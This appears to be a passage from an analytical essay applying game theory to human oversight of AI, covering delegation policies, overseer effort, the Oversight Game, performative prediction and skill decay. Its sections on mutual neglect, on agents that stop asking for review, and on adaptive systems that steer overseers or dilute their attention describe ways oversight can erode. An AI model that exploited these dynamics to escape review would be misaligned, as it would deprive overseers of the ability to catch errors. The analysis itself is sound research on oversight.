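The policy hands over a case if the expected correction is worth more than the review. Let a correction be worth 1 and a review cost 0.15, as in an organisation that loses 50 from each error and pays 7.5 for each review. The case at place x is then worth handing over if 0.5 × (1 − x) × e > 0.15. For any effort above 0.3, the best share is therefore

d = 1 − 0.3/e.

Combining the two equations gives 2e² − e − 0.3 = 0, whose only positive solution is an effort of about 0.71. At that effort, the policy hands over about 58 percent of cases. These two choices form the model's only Nash equilibrium. The cases the overseer receives are wrong 36 percent of the time, which makes 0.71 the overseer's best level of effort. The last case handed over is wrong 21 percent of the time, so the expected benefit of reviewing it is 0.21 × 0.71 = 0.15, equal to the cost of the review.

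### Why it pays to hand over less

A policy that commits first can take the overseer's reaction into account, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium. Its net gain per output is the errors caught minus the cost of reviews,

e × (0.5d − 0.25d²) − 0.15d.

Replacing e with 1 − 0.5d and maximising the policy's gain per output gives d of about 0.41 and e of about 0.79. The policy hands over fewer cases than in the Nash equilibrium and gains 0.068 per output instead of 0.059.

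The difference comes from the overseer's attention. Suppose the policy starts at the Nash equilibrium and sends the overseer ten more cases per 1,000. These contain about two errors, and the overseer catches enough of them to justify the ten reviews. But the new cases are easier than the rest, so they lower the average error rate, and effort falls by 0.005. The overseer then corrects about one fewer of the 206 errors that were already being sent. A policy that treats effort as fixed doesn't account for this loss, because it occurs among the hard cases rather than the ones just added.

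| Policy | Cases handed over per 1,000 | Effort | Errors caught | Errors left | Net gain per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over everything | 1,000 | 0.50 | 125 | 125 | −0.025 |
| Assume full effort | 700 | 0.65 | 148 | 102 | 0.043 |
| Nash equilibrium | 578 | 0.71 | 146 | 104 | 0.059 |
| Commit first | 414 | 0.79 | 130 | 120 | 0.068 |
| Show the overseer each case's risk | 452 | 0.55 to 1 | 139 | 111 | 0.071 |

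The committed policy lets through 16 more errors than the Nash equilibrium, but it does better overall because it requires 164 fewer reviews. An organisation that cared only about errors would hand over two thirds of the cases, since handing over more would reduce the number of errors caught. With a lower review cost, committing also improves accuracy. At a cost of 0.05, the committed policy catches 146 errors with 573 reviews, while the Nash equilibrium catches 142 with 829.

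However, the commitment has to hold. Once the overseer's effort is at 0.79, the policy's best response is to hand over 62 percent of cases, which would raise its gain to 0.077 until the overseer noticed that the cases had become easier. A threshold automatically retuned on recent catch rates would make this change. An organisation that wants the committed outcome has to keep the threshold fixed, or at least account for the expected fall in effort when retuning it.

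It can also avoid the problem by showing the overseer how risky each case is. She then puts 1 − x effort into the case at place x, and an extra easy case takes no attention away from a hard one. The Nash and Stackelberg policies become the same, and the gain is slightly higher than with commitment alone. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues had this kind of information when they saw the AI's probability for each statement. The last row of the table assumes that the scores are right and that the overseer believes them.

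Ignoring the other side's response can do much more harm than it does here. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) studies a person who gives a machine the kinds of task it does better than they do. It compares a machine built to do well on all tasks with one built for the tasks the person will delegate. In some settings, the team with the all-task machine can do arbitrarily badly, while the loss with the other machine stays constant.

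In an invented example, half of a doctor's patients have a condition that the doctor can see and the machine can't, and they need a dose of 100. The others need 20 or 30, depending on a blood marker that only the machine can read. A machine designed for all patients recommends the average dose for each marker result, 60 or 65, which is wrong for every patient. The doctor therefore ignores it and gives the second group 25. If the machine is instead designed for the second group, it recommends 20 or 30, the doctor uses it only for them, and every patient gets the right dose.

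Anticipating how overseers will respond helps only if the designer predicts their response correctly, and real people may not check harder when the AI hands them a decision. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withholds predictions likely to mislead clinicians and asks them to decide alone. This partly reversed the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a prediction made significantly more false negative errors.

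### When several equilibria exist

The example has a single equilibrium because sending more cases lowers the overseer's effort, while higher effort leads the policy to send more cases. If the two responses instead reinforce each other, there may be several equilibria.

Take a policy that sends cases only to overseers with a good record, and an overseer who loses attentiveness when idle. Keep the same ranking and review cost, but let the catch rate be 0.2 + d, up to a maximum of 1, so that it depends on practice instead of on the average error rate. Three combinations then satisfy both responses:

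| Share handed over | Catch rate | Net gain per output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.088 |

In the first row, the overseer would catch only a fifth of the errors because she gets no practice. Even the most uncertain case, wrong half the time, would bring in 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, less than its review costs, so the policy rightly sends her nothing. In the last row, the same person catches 84 percent of the errors she receives and the policy rightly sends her most cases. An audit of either team would find that the policy fitted its overseer's record. (Strictly speaking, the overseer's side is a habit here and not a choice, but the two sides still have to agree. Which of the three points a team would actually settle at depends on their stability.)

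Here, a policy that accounts for the effect of practice would delegate more cases to the human instead of fewer. It would hand over 80 percent of cases, which would bring the catch rate to 1 and the gain to 0.12. Reviewing some of these cases would reduce the gain if considered alone, but it keeps the overseer ready for the others. A designer therefore needs to know whether extra cases mainly dilute an overseer's attention or mainly keep the overseer in practice.

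Bad equilibria can arise without conflicting aims. *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that when skill and delegation both adjust to reduce the same measure of expected error, the high-skill and low-skill end points described earlier still arise.

### The Oversight Game

In the models so far, the policy sorts separate cases. But an AI agent carrying out a long task takes a series of actions, each of which changes what it can do next. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this situation with two choices for each side. The agent has already learned how to act, and a control layer around it learns when to involve a human. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the AI side either *plays*, carrying it out, or *asks*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*.

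| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace it or shut the system down |

The human can't intervene unless the AI asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent agents that work too fast or too independently for people to interrupt, and to isolate the incentives that would make an agent defer.

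This is a Markov game: the players' choices affect the situation they face next, and each player's value is the expected sum of present and future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. It is a *Markov potential game* if there is a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player alone changes policy. The simplest case is a team game, where both players receive the same reward and the potential is their shared value. In a potential game, any change that benefits the player making it also raises the potential, so suitable learning methods bring the players close to a Nash equilibrium even if each learns independently.

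By the first theorem, if an AI benefits from switching from asking to playing in one situation, the switch can't make the human worse off. The proof splits each player's value into the potential and a remainder that the player's own policy can't change, so if the AI gains from the switch, the potential must have risen. The human's value changes by the same amount, plus any change in the human's remainder. Overman and Bayati assume that the human's remainder doesn't fall when the AI asks less, which they call the ask-burden assumption. This assumption would fail for a reviewer whose pay depends on the number of requests.

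The theorem holds the human's policy fixed, so it doesn't cover what happens if the human becomes less attentive after the AI stops asking. The result also follows almost automatically in a team game, as the paper acknowledges, because anything that raises one player's value raises the other's.

The theorem weakens if each player also has private rewards or penalties of up to κ per step. A switch that benefits the AI can then leave the human worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. In one of the paper's experiments, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the limit is 200, which is four times the penalty for an unsafe action and so offers little practical protection.

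The second theorem uses a shared reward that penalizes each unsafe action, request and act of oversight, and assumes that at least one pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action. Among all such pairs, the one with the lowest oversight penalty is an equilibrium, provided that players consider only changes that keep the team safe. This follows from the definition, because if a safe change reduced the oversight penalty, the original pair would not have had the lowest one.

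A large enough penalty λ can replace the restriction to safe changes. If every unsafe pair of policies causes a violation with probability at least η, the best pair overall is safe when

λ > (cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ) × η).

With costs of 0.1 each and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 50 meets this condition only if η is above 40 percent. If policies go wrong once in a hundred runs, the penalty would have to be above 2,000.

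Neither theorem rules out mutual neglect. When asking and overseeing each carry a penalty, the AI's best response to a human who always trusts is to always play, because asking would change nothing. Likewise, the human's best response to an AI that always plays is to always trust. This pair of policies is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, however many unsafe actions it allows. The convergence result guarantees only that learning approaches some equilibrium.

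### What the experiments tested

Overman and Bayati first trained an agent to cross a 10-by-12 grid, then put lava in three places along its route. The agent could not learn to avoid the lava. A simulated human could recognise immediate danger but had no information about the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. The team received a penalty of 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

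At first, the AI asked and the human oversaw about half the time, and about 15 percent of runs involved a violation. The violations stopped within 2,500 rounds of training, and the two eventually intervened in 28 percent of steps. When the researchers instead set separate penalties of 0.05 for asking and 0.5 for overseeing, the AI asked in about 40 percent of steps, the human oversaw in about 32 percent, and the team still avoided the lava.

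The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email or payment services. In one, a user wants party guests to have access to a smart lock from 8 pm but doesn't mention an end time. Each request and each act of oversight reduced the payoff by 3. By the paper's calculation, intervening only at the scenario's two risky points would give an average payoff of about 21, compared with −18 for intervening everywhere and −32 for never intervening.

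Language models played both the AI and the human. They were trained on 114 scenarios and tested on the other 30. The AI model asked and the "human" model oversaw more than 99 percent of the time at risky points, but less than 4 percent of the time at safe ones. Both models were already instructed to intervene when a task was risky or ambiguous, and they intervened at about 85 percent of risky points when training began. Much of what they learned was to stop intervening at safe points, where they had started by intervening 40 to 50 percent of the time.

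These starting rates kept the teams away from mutual neglect, in which the human stops looking and the AI stops asking. At the smart lock's second risky point, acting without oversight has an expected penalty of 30. Overseeing carries a penalty of 3, so it is worthwhile only if the AI asks there more than roughly 10 percent of the time. The experiments show that cooperative players can learn to coordinate, but not whether a team already in mutual neglect would recover.

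### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the Oversight Game, both players know which situations are dangerous. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), only the AI knows the quality of its proposal, and only the human knows how much she values each possible result. They still share a reward. In a contextual bandit, each round presents a new situation that earlier actions didn't shape, although the players' beliefs carry over. This makes a single round simple enough to solve exactly.

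Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors detect a collapsing bracket that the operator can't see. For this operator, the proposal is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is hazardous. Stopping the robot is worth 0, a request costs 100 and overseeing is free. The operator believes that 30 percent of such proposals are hazardous, so she values an unknown one at

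0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

This is positive, so the operator will let the robot proceed if she learns nothing from the request itself. The robot foresees this and goes ahead without wasting 100 on asking, and the stack will probably fall. Yet the robot knew of the danger, and the operator would have stopped it if she had known too.

The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the proposal is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot doesn't know whether it is working for this cautious operator or for one who would want the item anyway, and considers the two equally likely. Asking about a hazard is worthwhile if the probability that the operator is cautious is above 100/840, or about 12 percent. The operator's prior belief of 30 percent doesn't affect this threshold.

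The prior matters when requests carry no information, because the operator then intervenes only if she believes that more than 34 percent (430/1,270) of proposals are hazardous. Tong calls the region between the two rules a "slab" of avoidable harm, where the AI has detected a danger and stopping would help, but the human would not intervene.

This produces another case in which greater reliability leaves the operator worse off. If 40 percent of proposals were hazardous, she would stop the robot whenever it asked. It would ask only about hazards, and she would gain an average of 0.6 × 430 − 0.4 × 100 = 218 per proposal. With the safer robot, which she doesn't stop, she gains 49.

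Requests are informative only if the AI doesn't make too many of them. Suppose that 5 percent of proposals are hazardous and the robot asks about all of those. The operator will intervene on request only if the chance of a hazard is at least 34 percent, which requires the robot to ask about fewer than roughly 10 percent of the safe proposals. Similarly, a coding assistant's requests carry very little information if it asks permission for nearly every command. Extra requests make each request less informative in this model, much as extra easy cases reduce attention in the two-response example.

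Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from results. Tong assumes that the quality of the robot's proposals is a lasting property, so each outcome gives her evidence about it. In the warehouse, a hazardous proposal leads to a fallen stack or a dropped item 90 percent of the time, and a sound one never does, so one accident is usually enough. Learning can be slow when outcomes are less informative. On average, she has to see at least L/η outcomes, where L is the distance in log odds between her belief and the 34 percent threshold, and η is the average information in each outcome. (This η is unrelated to the violation probability above.) If she starts at 1 percent and η is 0.1, she needs an average of at least about 40 outcomes.

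The robot can shorten this by asking even though it expects her to ignore the first request. If she understands afterwards that it asks only about hazards, she will intervene from the next round on. If a reward in the next round is worth 90 percent of the same reward today, this strategy does better than never asking when the chance that she is the cautious kind exceeds 13 percent. Tong compares it only with never asking, so the result doesn't show that it does better than learning from accidents. How best to combine asking with learning from accidents is an open problem.

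### Oversight that comes in degrees

In both versions of the Oversight Game, the human either oversees or doesn't, with no levels of effort in between. In the experiments, overseeing after a request always prevents the immediate danger, which corresponds to a catch rate of 1. The human in Tong's model can act on a mistaken belief about the proposal, but the model doesn't allow for her reading it carelessly.

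Partial effort would undermine the second theorem in particular. An overseer who catches 95 percent of dangerous actions has a 14 percent chance of missing at least one out of three. If such actions are unavoidable in the task, no pair of policies is perfectly safe, and the theorem doesn't apply. A designer could still set a penalty and look for the best compromise, but could no longer guarantee zero violations.

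The shared reward also hides the dilution problem. If the overseer already chooses the best effort for the team, a slight drop in effort saves about as much as it loses in missed errors. In the two-response example, the loss outweighs the saving because the overseer's effort depends on her own stake, while the policy subtracts a fixed amount for each review and counts the full value of each correction. A fuller model would need graded effort and an overseer whose stake differs from the organisation's, even before adding separate aims for the AI side.

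*Who Should Do What?* partly achieves this. A coordinator assigns each task to the AI, to the human or to a human who reviews the AI's work, and the human's effort adapts to the AI's accuracy. The solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which one player's choices can limit the other's options as well as affect how much each gains. The paper gives conditions under which adaptive delegation supports effective cooperation and finds in numerical experiments that it improves overall performance. Like the Oversight Game, the model has yet to be tested with human overseers who can choose how carefully to check the AI's work.

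## When mutual adaptation settles, cycles or runs away

Whether the overseer and the delegation policy ever reach a Nash equilibrium depends on how strongly each reacts to the other.

Suppose they take turns. The policy hands over a share d of the cases, the overseer adjusts her effort e to them, the policy adjusts the share to her new effort, and so on. Close to the equilibrium, each response is roughly a straight line. Let a be the change in effort for each unit change in the share, and b the change in the share for each unit change in effort. If the share starts out too high by a small gap g, effort will be off by a × g and the next share will be off by

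a × b × g.

Each round therefore multiplies the gap by the product of the two slopes. If the product lies between −1 and 1, the gap shrinks and the two sides settle. If it is below −1, the share swings above and below the equilibrium, by more each time. If it is above 1, the share moves further from the equilibrium in the same direction each round.

In the two-response example, the overseer chooses e = 1 − 0.5d, which has a slope of −0.5. The policy's best response is d = 1 − 0.3/e, with a slope of 0.3/e², or about 0.6 at the equilibrium. The product of the two slopes is about −0.3, so if the policy starts by handing over 100 cases per 1,000 too many, it hands over about 30 too few in the next round and 9 too many in the one after.

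Now suppose the policy follows a steeper rule through the same equilibrium, where d is about 0.58 and e about 0.71:

d = 0.58 + 3 × (e − 0.71),

with d never below 0 or above 1. Whenever effort rises by 0.01, this policy hands over 30 more cases per 1,000. The product of the slopes is −1.5. In the table, the policy starts by handing over just 20 cases too many. The last column shows a more cautious version that moves only halfway to its new target each time.

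| Round | Cases per 1,000, full adjustment | Overseer's effort in response | Cases per 1,000, halfway adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 0.70 | 600 |
| 1 | 550 | 0.73 | 575 |
| 2 | 625 | 0.69 | 581 |
| 3 | 513 | 0.74 | 580 |
| 4 | 681 | 0.66 | 580 |
| 5 | 428 | 0.79 | 580 |
| 6 | 808 | 0.60 | 580 |
| 7 | 238 | 0.88 | 580 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 580 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.00 | 580 |

With full adjustment, the policy eventually alternates between handing over everything and handing over nothing. The team misses 125 errors per 1,000 outputs when the overseer reviews everything and 250 when she reviews nothing, compared with 104 at the equilibrium.

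The alternation requires the policy to have information about how attentive the overseer would be if it sent her a case. A system that learns about her only from the cases she reviews might not resume sending them once it has stopped.

A slope of 3 is plausible. In the example, the AI's error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 50 percent, so a small change in the cut-off affects few cases. If about five times as many outputs had error probabilities near the cut-off, the policy's best response would itself have a slope of about 3 there. An AI that gives many of its outputs nearly the same confidence score would produce this bunching.

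### Smaller steps and older information

If the policy moves a fraction s of the way to its target and the overseer still adjusts fully, each round multiplies the gap by

1 − s × (1 − product of slopes).

With a product of −1.5 and s = 0.5, this is −0.25, so the share soon settles. It would also settle with any step of less than 80 percent of the way. Moving a tenth of the way each time avoids swings but is slow, taking eight rounds to close 90 percent of the gap.

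If both sides adjust smoothly and see each other's changes immediately, a negative product never destabilises them, however large in magnitude. Effort starts to fall as soon as the policy starts to add cases, so the policy stops adding them before it overshoots far. The share may still swing around the equilibrium, but by less each time. Only a product above 1 is unstable in this case, because each small move then makes another in the same direction worthwhile. Adjusting more slowly only delays the move away from equilibrium.

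Real policies are often based on old information, because people can take weeks to discover errors. The next table shows how the halfway rule behaves when it uses older figures for the overseer's effort.

| Age of the effort figure | Average change in the size of the swings, per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current | × 0.25 | Settles in about three rounds |
| One round old | × 0.87 | Settles slowly |
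| Two rounds old | × 0.99 | Barely settles |
| Three rounds old | × 1.02 | Swings grow |

A drop in effort may show up in the figures only after the policy has already cut the share and the overseer has recovered. The policy then cuts the share again, in response to a problem that no longer exists. Old figures can't cause growing swings in this setup if the product of the slopes is between −1 and 1, but they make the team slower to settle.

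Averaging recent figures can dampen the swings, unlike using a single old one. If the full-adjustment policy responded to the overseer's average effort over the last two rounds, its swings would shrink by about 13 percent a round instead of growing by half, because the highs and lows would partly cancel. An organisation whose handover share keeps swinging can therefore try smaller steps or a longer average before concluding that the overseer is erratic.

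### A tipping point

In the earlier example where practice keeps the overseer sharp, the catch rate is 0.2 + d, and three combinations satisfy both responses. The overseer's slope is 1, so the product equals the policy's slope. When the policy hands over 64 percent of cases, the product is about 0.4, and the combination is stable. When it hands over nothing, the product is zero, because a slightly better catch rate would still not justify any reviews, so that combination is also stable. When it hands over 16 percent, the product is about 2.4, and the combination is unstable.

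The 16 percent combination is a tipping point. If a policy starts by handing over 170 cases per 1,000, the number rises to 189, 229 and 301, and eventually to about 645. If it starts at 140, the number falls to 118, then 56, then zero. Smaller steps would slow both changes without reversing them. To reverse the decline, the organisation would have to hand over more cases than the overseer's record justifies until practice had improved her catch rate.

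Stability therefore doesn't mean that a team is doing well. If an overseer wrongly assumes that she catches every error, she checks less and less until she stops checking altogether, and that end point is also stable.

### Models that change their own training data

Machine-learning researchers study a similar loop between a model and the world it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two medical cases. A prediction that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which fulfils the prediction. A prediction that a patient will return to hospital may lead to follow-up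 care that keeps the patient at home. In the stability test, the self-fulfilling loop corresponds to a positive product and the self-negating loop to a negative one.

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. Each new model learns from data that the previous model helped create. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it helps create gives the same model again. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is tested on the data it helps create.

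An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a stable model can differ from an optimal one. A model predicts a yes-or-no outcome for two groups, with a probability of 0.5 + θ for one group and 0.5 − θ for the other. The true probabilities are 0.5 + (μ + εθ) and 0.5 − (μ + εθ), so predicting a larger difference between the groups makes the true difference larger. Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so each round multiplies the distance from the stable value by ε. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a model that starts at θ = 0.2 moves to 0.25, then to 0.263, and settles at 0.267, where its predictions match the true probabilities. Yet the model with the smallest average squared error has θ = 0.4. It predicts 90 percent for a group whose true rate is 80 percent, but the exaggeration makes outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. The stable model is the best fit when the data are treated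 as fixed, much like the policy in a Nash equilibrium, while the optimal model is the best once the response to its predictions is included, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β measures how much the slope of the loss function changes when the data or the model changes, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less a shift in the data moves the best model. The left-hand side is an upper limit on the multiplier for each round, so the condition generalizes the slope test.

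If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one simple case, the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is 0.5 or higher, and always 1 when it is lower. The retrained predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Diners would create this pattern if they all avoided any restaurant that an app predicted would be full.

For oversight, the condition is stricter than necessary because it limits the size of the response regardless of its direction. It would rule out the steep delegation rule above, even though that rule settles when the policy moves halfway. The paper's separate guarantee for small retraining steps requires the data to be even less sensitive to the model. The condition is also too lenient, because the theory assumes that a model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it. An overseer who has grown used to a system breaks this assumption, because her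 response depends on what she has already seen.

### A model trained on the people it advises

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) applies the idea to human-AI teams. A company deploys a model, people make decisions with its advice, and the company trains the next model on those decisions. A healthcare company might train on doctors' diagnoses because it can't afford to establish every patient's true condition.

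A curve can describe the team by showing how good people's decisions are at each level of model quality. If each new model copies those decisions perfectly, it is as good as the people were in the previous round. Each new model is then better than the last where people improve on the model's advice, and worse where they make it worse. The process stops at a stable point, where people's decisions are as good as the model's advice. A continuous curve has at least one such point and may have several.

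The company can't tell a good stable point from a bad one, because it measures the model by how well it matches people's decisions. The match can be perfect when the model and the people are both wrong. Sühr and colleagues therefore recommend that experts verify at least some of the decisions before a model learns from them. Similarly, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), models that learn from generated text can degenerate over repeated rounds, but fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise them.

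To estimate a curve of this kind, the researchers recruited 1,408 people in the UK and kept 1,289 for the analysis. Each person solved ten knapsack problems, which involved choosing the most valuable set from 18 items without exceeding a weight limit, with up to three minutes per problem. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers knew how good each answer was. Participants earned £2 if their solutions averaged at least 70 percent of the best possible value, about ten percentage points more than random packing achieves. Some worked alone, and others saw a suggestion from one of six models of varying quality.

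| Advice | Average quality of the advice | Average quality of people's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Worst model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Best model | 92% | 92.6% |

The models differed by 20 points, but the people who used them differed by only about three, so the slope of the curve is roughly 0.16, far below 1. If the curve were a straight line, a company that started with the worst model would get close to 92 percent in two rounds. Sühr and colleagues place the stable point at 92 percent because people's improvement on the best model was too small to distinguish from chance.

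Some people submitted the worse of two solutions even though the screen showed the value of both their own and the model's. People followed better models more often, but when they departed from a better model's suggestion, they were also more likely to submit something worse. Automatically keeping the better solution would have raised the whole curve. This remedy suits knapsack problems, because anyone can compare two totals, but it doesn't suit diagnoses, which can't be compared that way.

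The experiment measured the curve but did not run the feedback loop, since the six models had learned from optimal solutions rather than from earlier participants. No model performed below 72 percent either, so the results cannot be used to locate where a downward spiral might begin. The location of the stable point also depends on the scoring method. When the researchers counted only perfect solutions, they found none in the range they tested.

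They also tested whether bonuses improve quality. Participants without a model received no bonus, or 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point of average quality above 70. At the highest rate, someone who averaged 90 percent would earn an extra £4, twice the basic payment. Average quality was between 88.6 and 90 percent in every group, with no significant differences, and the group offered the highest bonus had the lowest average. Misunderstanding of the bonus probably doesn't explain this result, because adding a quiz about it made little difference.

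The experiment by Sühr and colleagues leaves open whether a bonus would make people check a good model's advice more carefully. They infer that bonuses are unlikely to shift the curve, assuming that money matters at least as much to people without advice as to people with it. The running example suggests that the opposite is possible. An overseer who expects half the outputs to be wrong already checks fully, so doubling her stake changes nothing. If she expects 10 percent to be wrong, doubling her stake raises her effort from 0.2 to 0.4. Likewise, participants who packed a knapsack alone had no ready-made answer to accept, and many may already have been doing their best.

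### Playing against an adaptive machine

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) let people and a machine adapt to each other. Participants used a mouse or touchscreen to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's length depended on the position they chose and on a hidden number, which the machine adjusted to reduce a different quantity. The two objectives were neither aligned nor directly opposed. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants.

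In the first experiment, the machine moved its number towards its best response at one of seven speeds. When it barely moved, people's typical choices were close to the Nash equilibrium. When it jumped straight to its best response, they were close to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader, which was better for the human. A likely reason is that the bar showed only the direct effect of a new position when the machine stood still, but also included the effect of the machine's reply when it reacted at once, so people could find the best overall result without ever seeing what the machine did.

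A delegation policy could use the same method with the roles reversed. If it tested several handover shares, running each one until the overseer had adjusted, and kept the best, it would reach 41 percent, the best share for a policy that can commit, instead of the Nash equilibrium's 58 percent.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same shift in a similar game, with 30 people in each version. In one version, players also saw a map of the costs around the cursor, and play moved back towards the Nash equilibrium. The map was calculated as if the machine's numbers would stay fixed, so it showed people the best position against a machine that doesn't react. A dashboard that showed an overseer the benefit of extra effort under the current delegation policy would have the same flaw.

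In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, the machine varied its response rule, estimated how people reacted and chose the best rule given that reaction. People then changed their behaviour, and the process repeated. Both sides' response rules moved towards a point where each side correctly predicts the other's reactions. People's costs fell and the machine's rose, but the change in people's positions was not statistically significant.

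The third experiment turned out worse for people. The machine varied how strongly it reacted to the person's position and kept shifting towards whatever lowered its own cost. Over repeated rounds, people ended up at the machine's preferred outcome, even though they were still choosing well given what the bar showed them. The machine needed only to measure its own results, without working out what people wanted.

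To see how this could happen in oversight, suppose a system makes the overseer fill in a form for every error she corrects. In the running example, with an AI error rate of 10 percent, her best effort without the form is 0.2. A form whose burden equals half her stake reduces it to 0.1, and one whose burden equals her whole stake reduces it to zero. A company that adjusted its forms by trial and error to get fewer interruptions could end up with forms this burdensome without anyone intending to discourage checking.

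These experiments support the idea that people can find a best response, and that the speed and form of a machine's adaptation affect the outcome. They are weaker evidence about vigilance. The participants always saw their exact cost, whereas an overseer doesn't see the errors she misses. Moving a mouse takes almost no effort, and the trials in Isa and colleagues' version lasted 25 seconds, too short for boredom or misplaced trust to build up. The results also don't rule out cycles, because both studies report median positions, which would hide swings around the middle.

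### Skill as a slower variable

An overseer's skill at finding errors changes much more slowly than her effort. Effort and the handover share can therefore stay close to their equilibrium while changes in skill gradually move it.

In the tipping-point example, the 0.2 in the catch rate is the skill the overseer keeps without recent practice. If it falls to 0.15, the share of cases handed over at the good equilibrium drops from 64 to 60 percent, and at 0.10 the share is 50 percent. At 0.09, the good equilibrium no longer exists and the share drops to zero. An organisation that watched only this share would therefore see a slow decline before the sudden collapse. Restoring the retained skill to 0.20 would not restart the handovers, because the policy hands over nothing until the catch rate exceeds 0.3.

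*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* models skill as a ladder. Workers climb faster when they put in more effort, and they slip down at a constant rate as they forget. In the long run, the ratio of workers on one rung to workers on the rung below equals the rate of climbing from the lower rung divided by the rate of slipping. If AI replaces effort, workers climb more slowly and more of them end up near the bottom.

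This example uses invented numbers and two rungs, with skill at 0 on the lower rung and 2 on the upper. A worker's input is the sum of skill, effort and the AI's contribution. The first unit of input adds 1 to output and each further unit adds 0.5. A worker's payoff is output minus 0.6 for each unit of effort, so workers make an effort only to reach the first unit of input. They slip at a rate of 1 and climb at a rate of 0.1 + 0.9 × effort.

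| AI's contribution | Effort on the lower rung | Share of workers who are skilled | Output, unskilled | Output, skilled | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 35% | 1 | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 1 | 2 | 1.09 |

A better AI never reduces the output of a worker at a given skill level, but average output ends up lower because fewer workers are skilled. Once unskilled workers make no effort, they can't reduce it further, so additional improvements in the AI raise average output again. The paper proves that, with two skill levels, output rises, falls and rises again as AI improves if skill fades fast enough and depends strongly enough on effort. If skill hardly fades, almost everyone reaches the top level and AI only helps. The danger of lower output is therefore greatest for new and advanced skills.

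The paper then assumes that skilled workers are also better at telling whether the AI has failed. This can split the workforce into a skilled and an unskilled group with few people in between, which the paper calls *skill polarisation*. Suppose the AI does the whole job 80 percent of the time and contributes nothing otherwise. A low-skilled worker who can't tell which has happened may find it best to make no effort. More skilled workers notice the failures and step in, so they keep practising. If workers drop one skill level at a rate of 1, and climb at a rate of 0.5 from the bottom level and 1.7 from the middle, then in the long run 43 percent are at the bottom, 21 percent in the middle and 36 percent at the top.

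The split occurs only if the AI is capable enough, the rate of forgetting is suitable and workers differ enough in their ability to judge the AI's output. If everyone judges it equally well, the distribution has a single peak. Workers at the bottom still climb occasionally, so nobody is permanently trapped. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, by contrast, a learner's starting skill can decide where they end up.

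One randomised trial, which the paper cites as motivation, gives some evidence for the mechanism. Developers learned a new Python library with or without AI assistance. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17 percent lower on later tests of understanding, code reading and debugging. Participants who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand kept up their learning, while those who delegated did not. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated learners may have picked the more demanding methods. The trial also measured how well people acquired new skills, not whether they lost existing ones. But reviewing AI-written code depends on code reading and debugging, so new developers who learn mainly by delegating may start out as weaker overseers.

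## When the AI or its developer has interests of its own

In the models so far, the overseer responds to an error rate that nobody chose, and the delegation policy is meant to help the team. But a developer can save money by skipping tests, and a training process can reward a model for answers that only look right. The error rate then depends partly on how likely the overseer is to check. This situation can be modeled as an inspection game, like ticket checks on a tram.

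Suppose a developer either tests each release properly or cuts corners. A developer who cuts corners gains 2 if the overseer doesn't check and loses 8 if she does. A check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and always finds the problem, which would otherwise lower it by 10.

| | Overseer checks | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer cuts corners** | Developer −8, overseer −1 | Developer 2, overseer −10 |
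| **Developer tests properly** | Developer 0, overseer −1 | Developer 0, overseer 0 |

As with tram passengers and inspectors, in every cell of the payoff table one side would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

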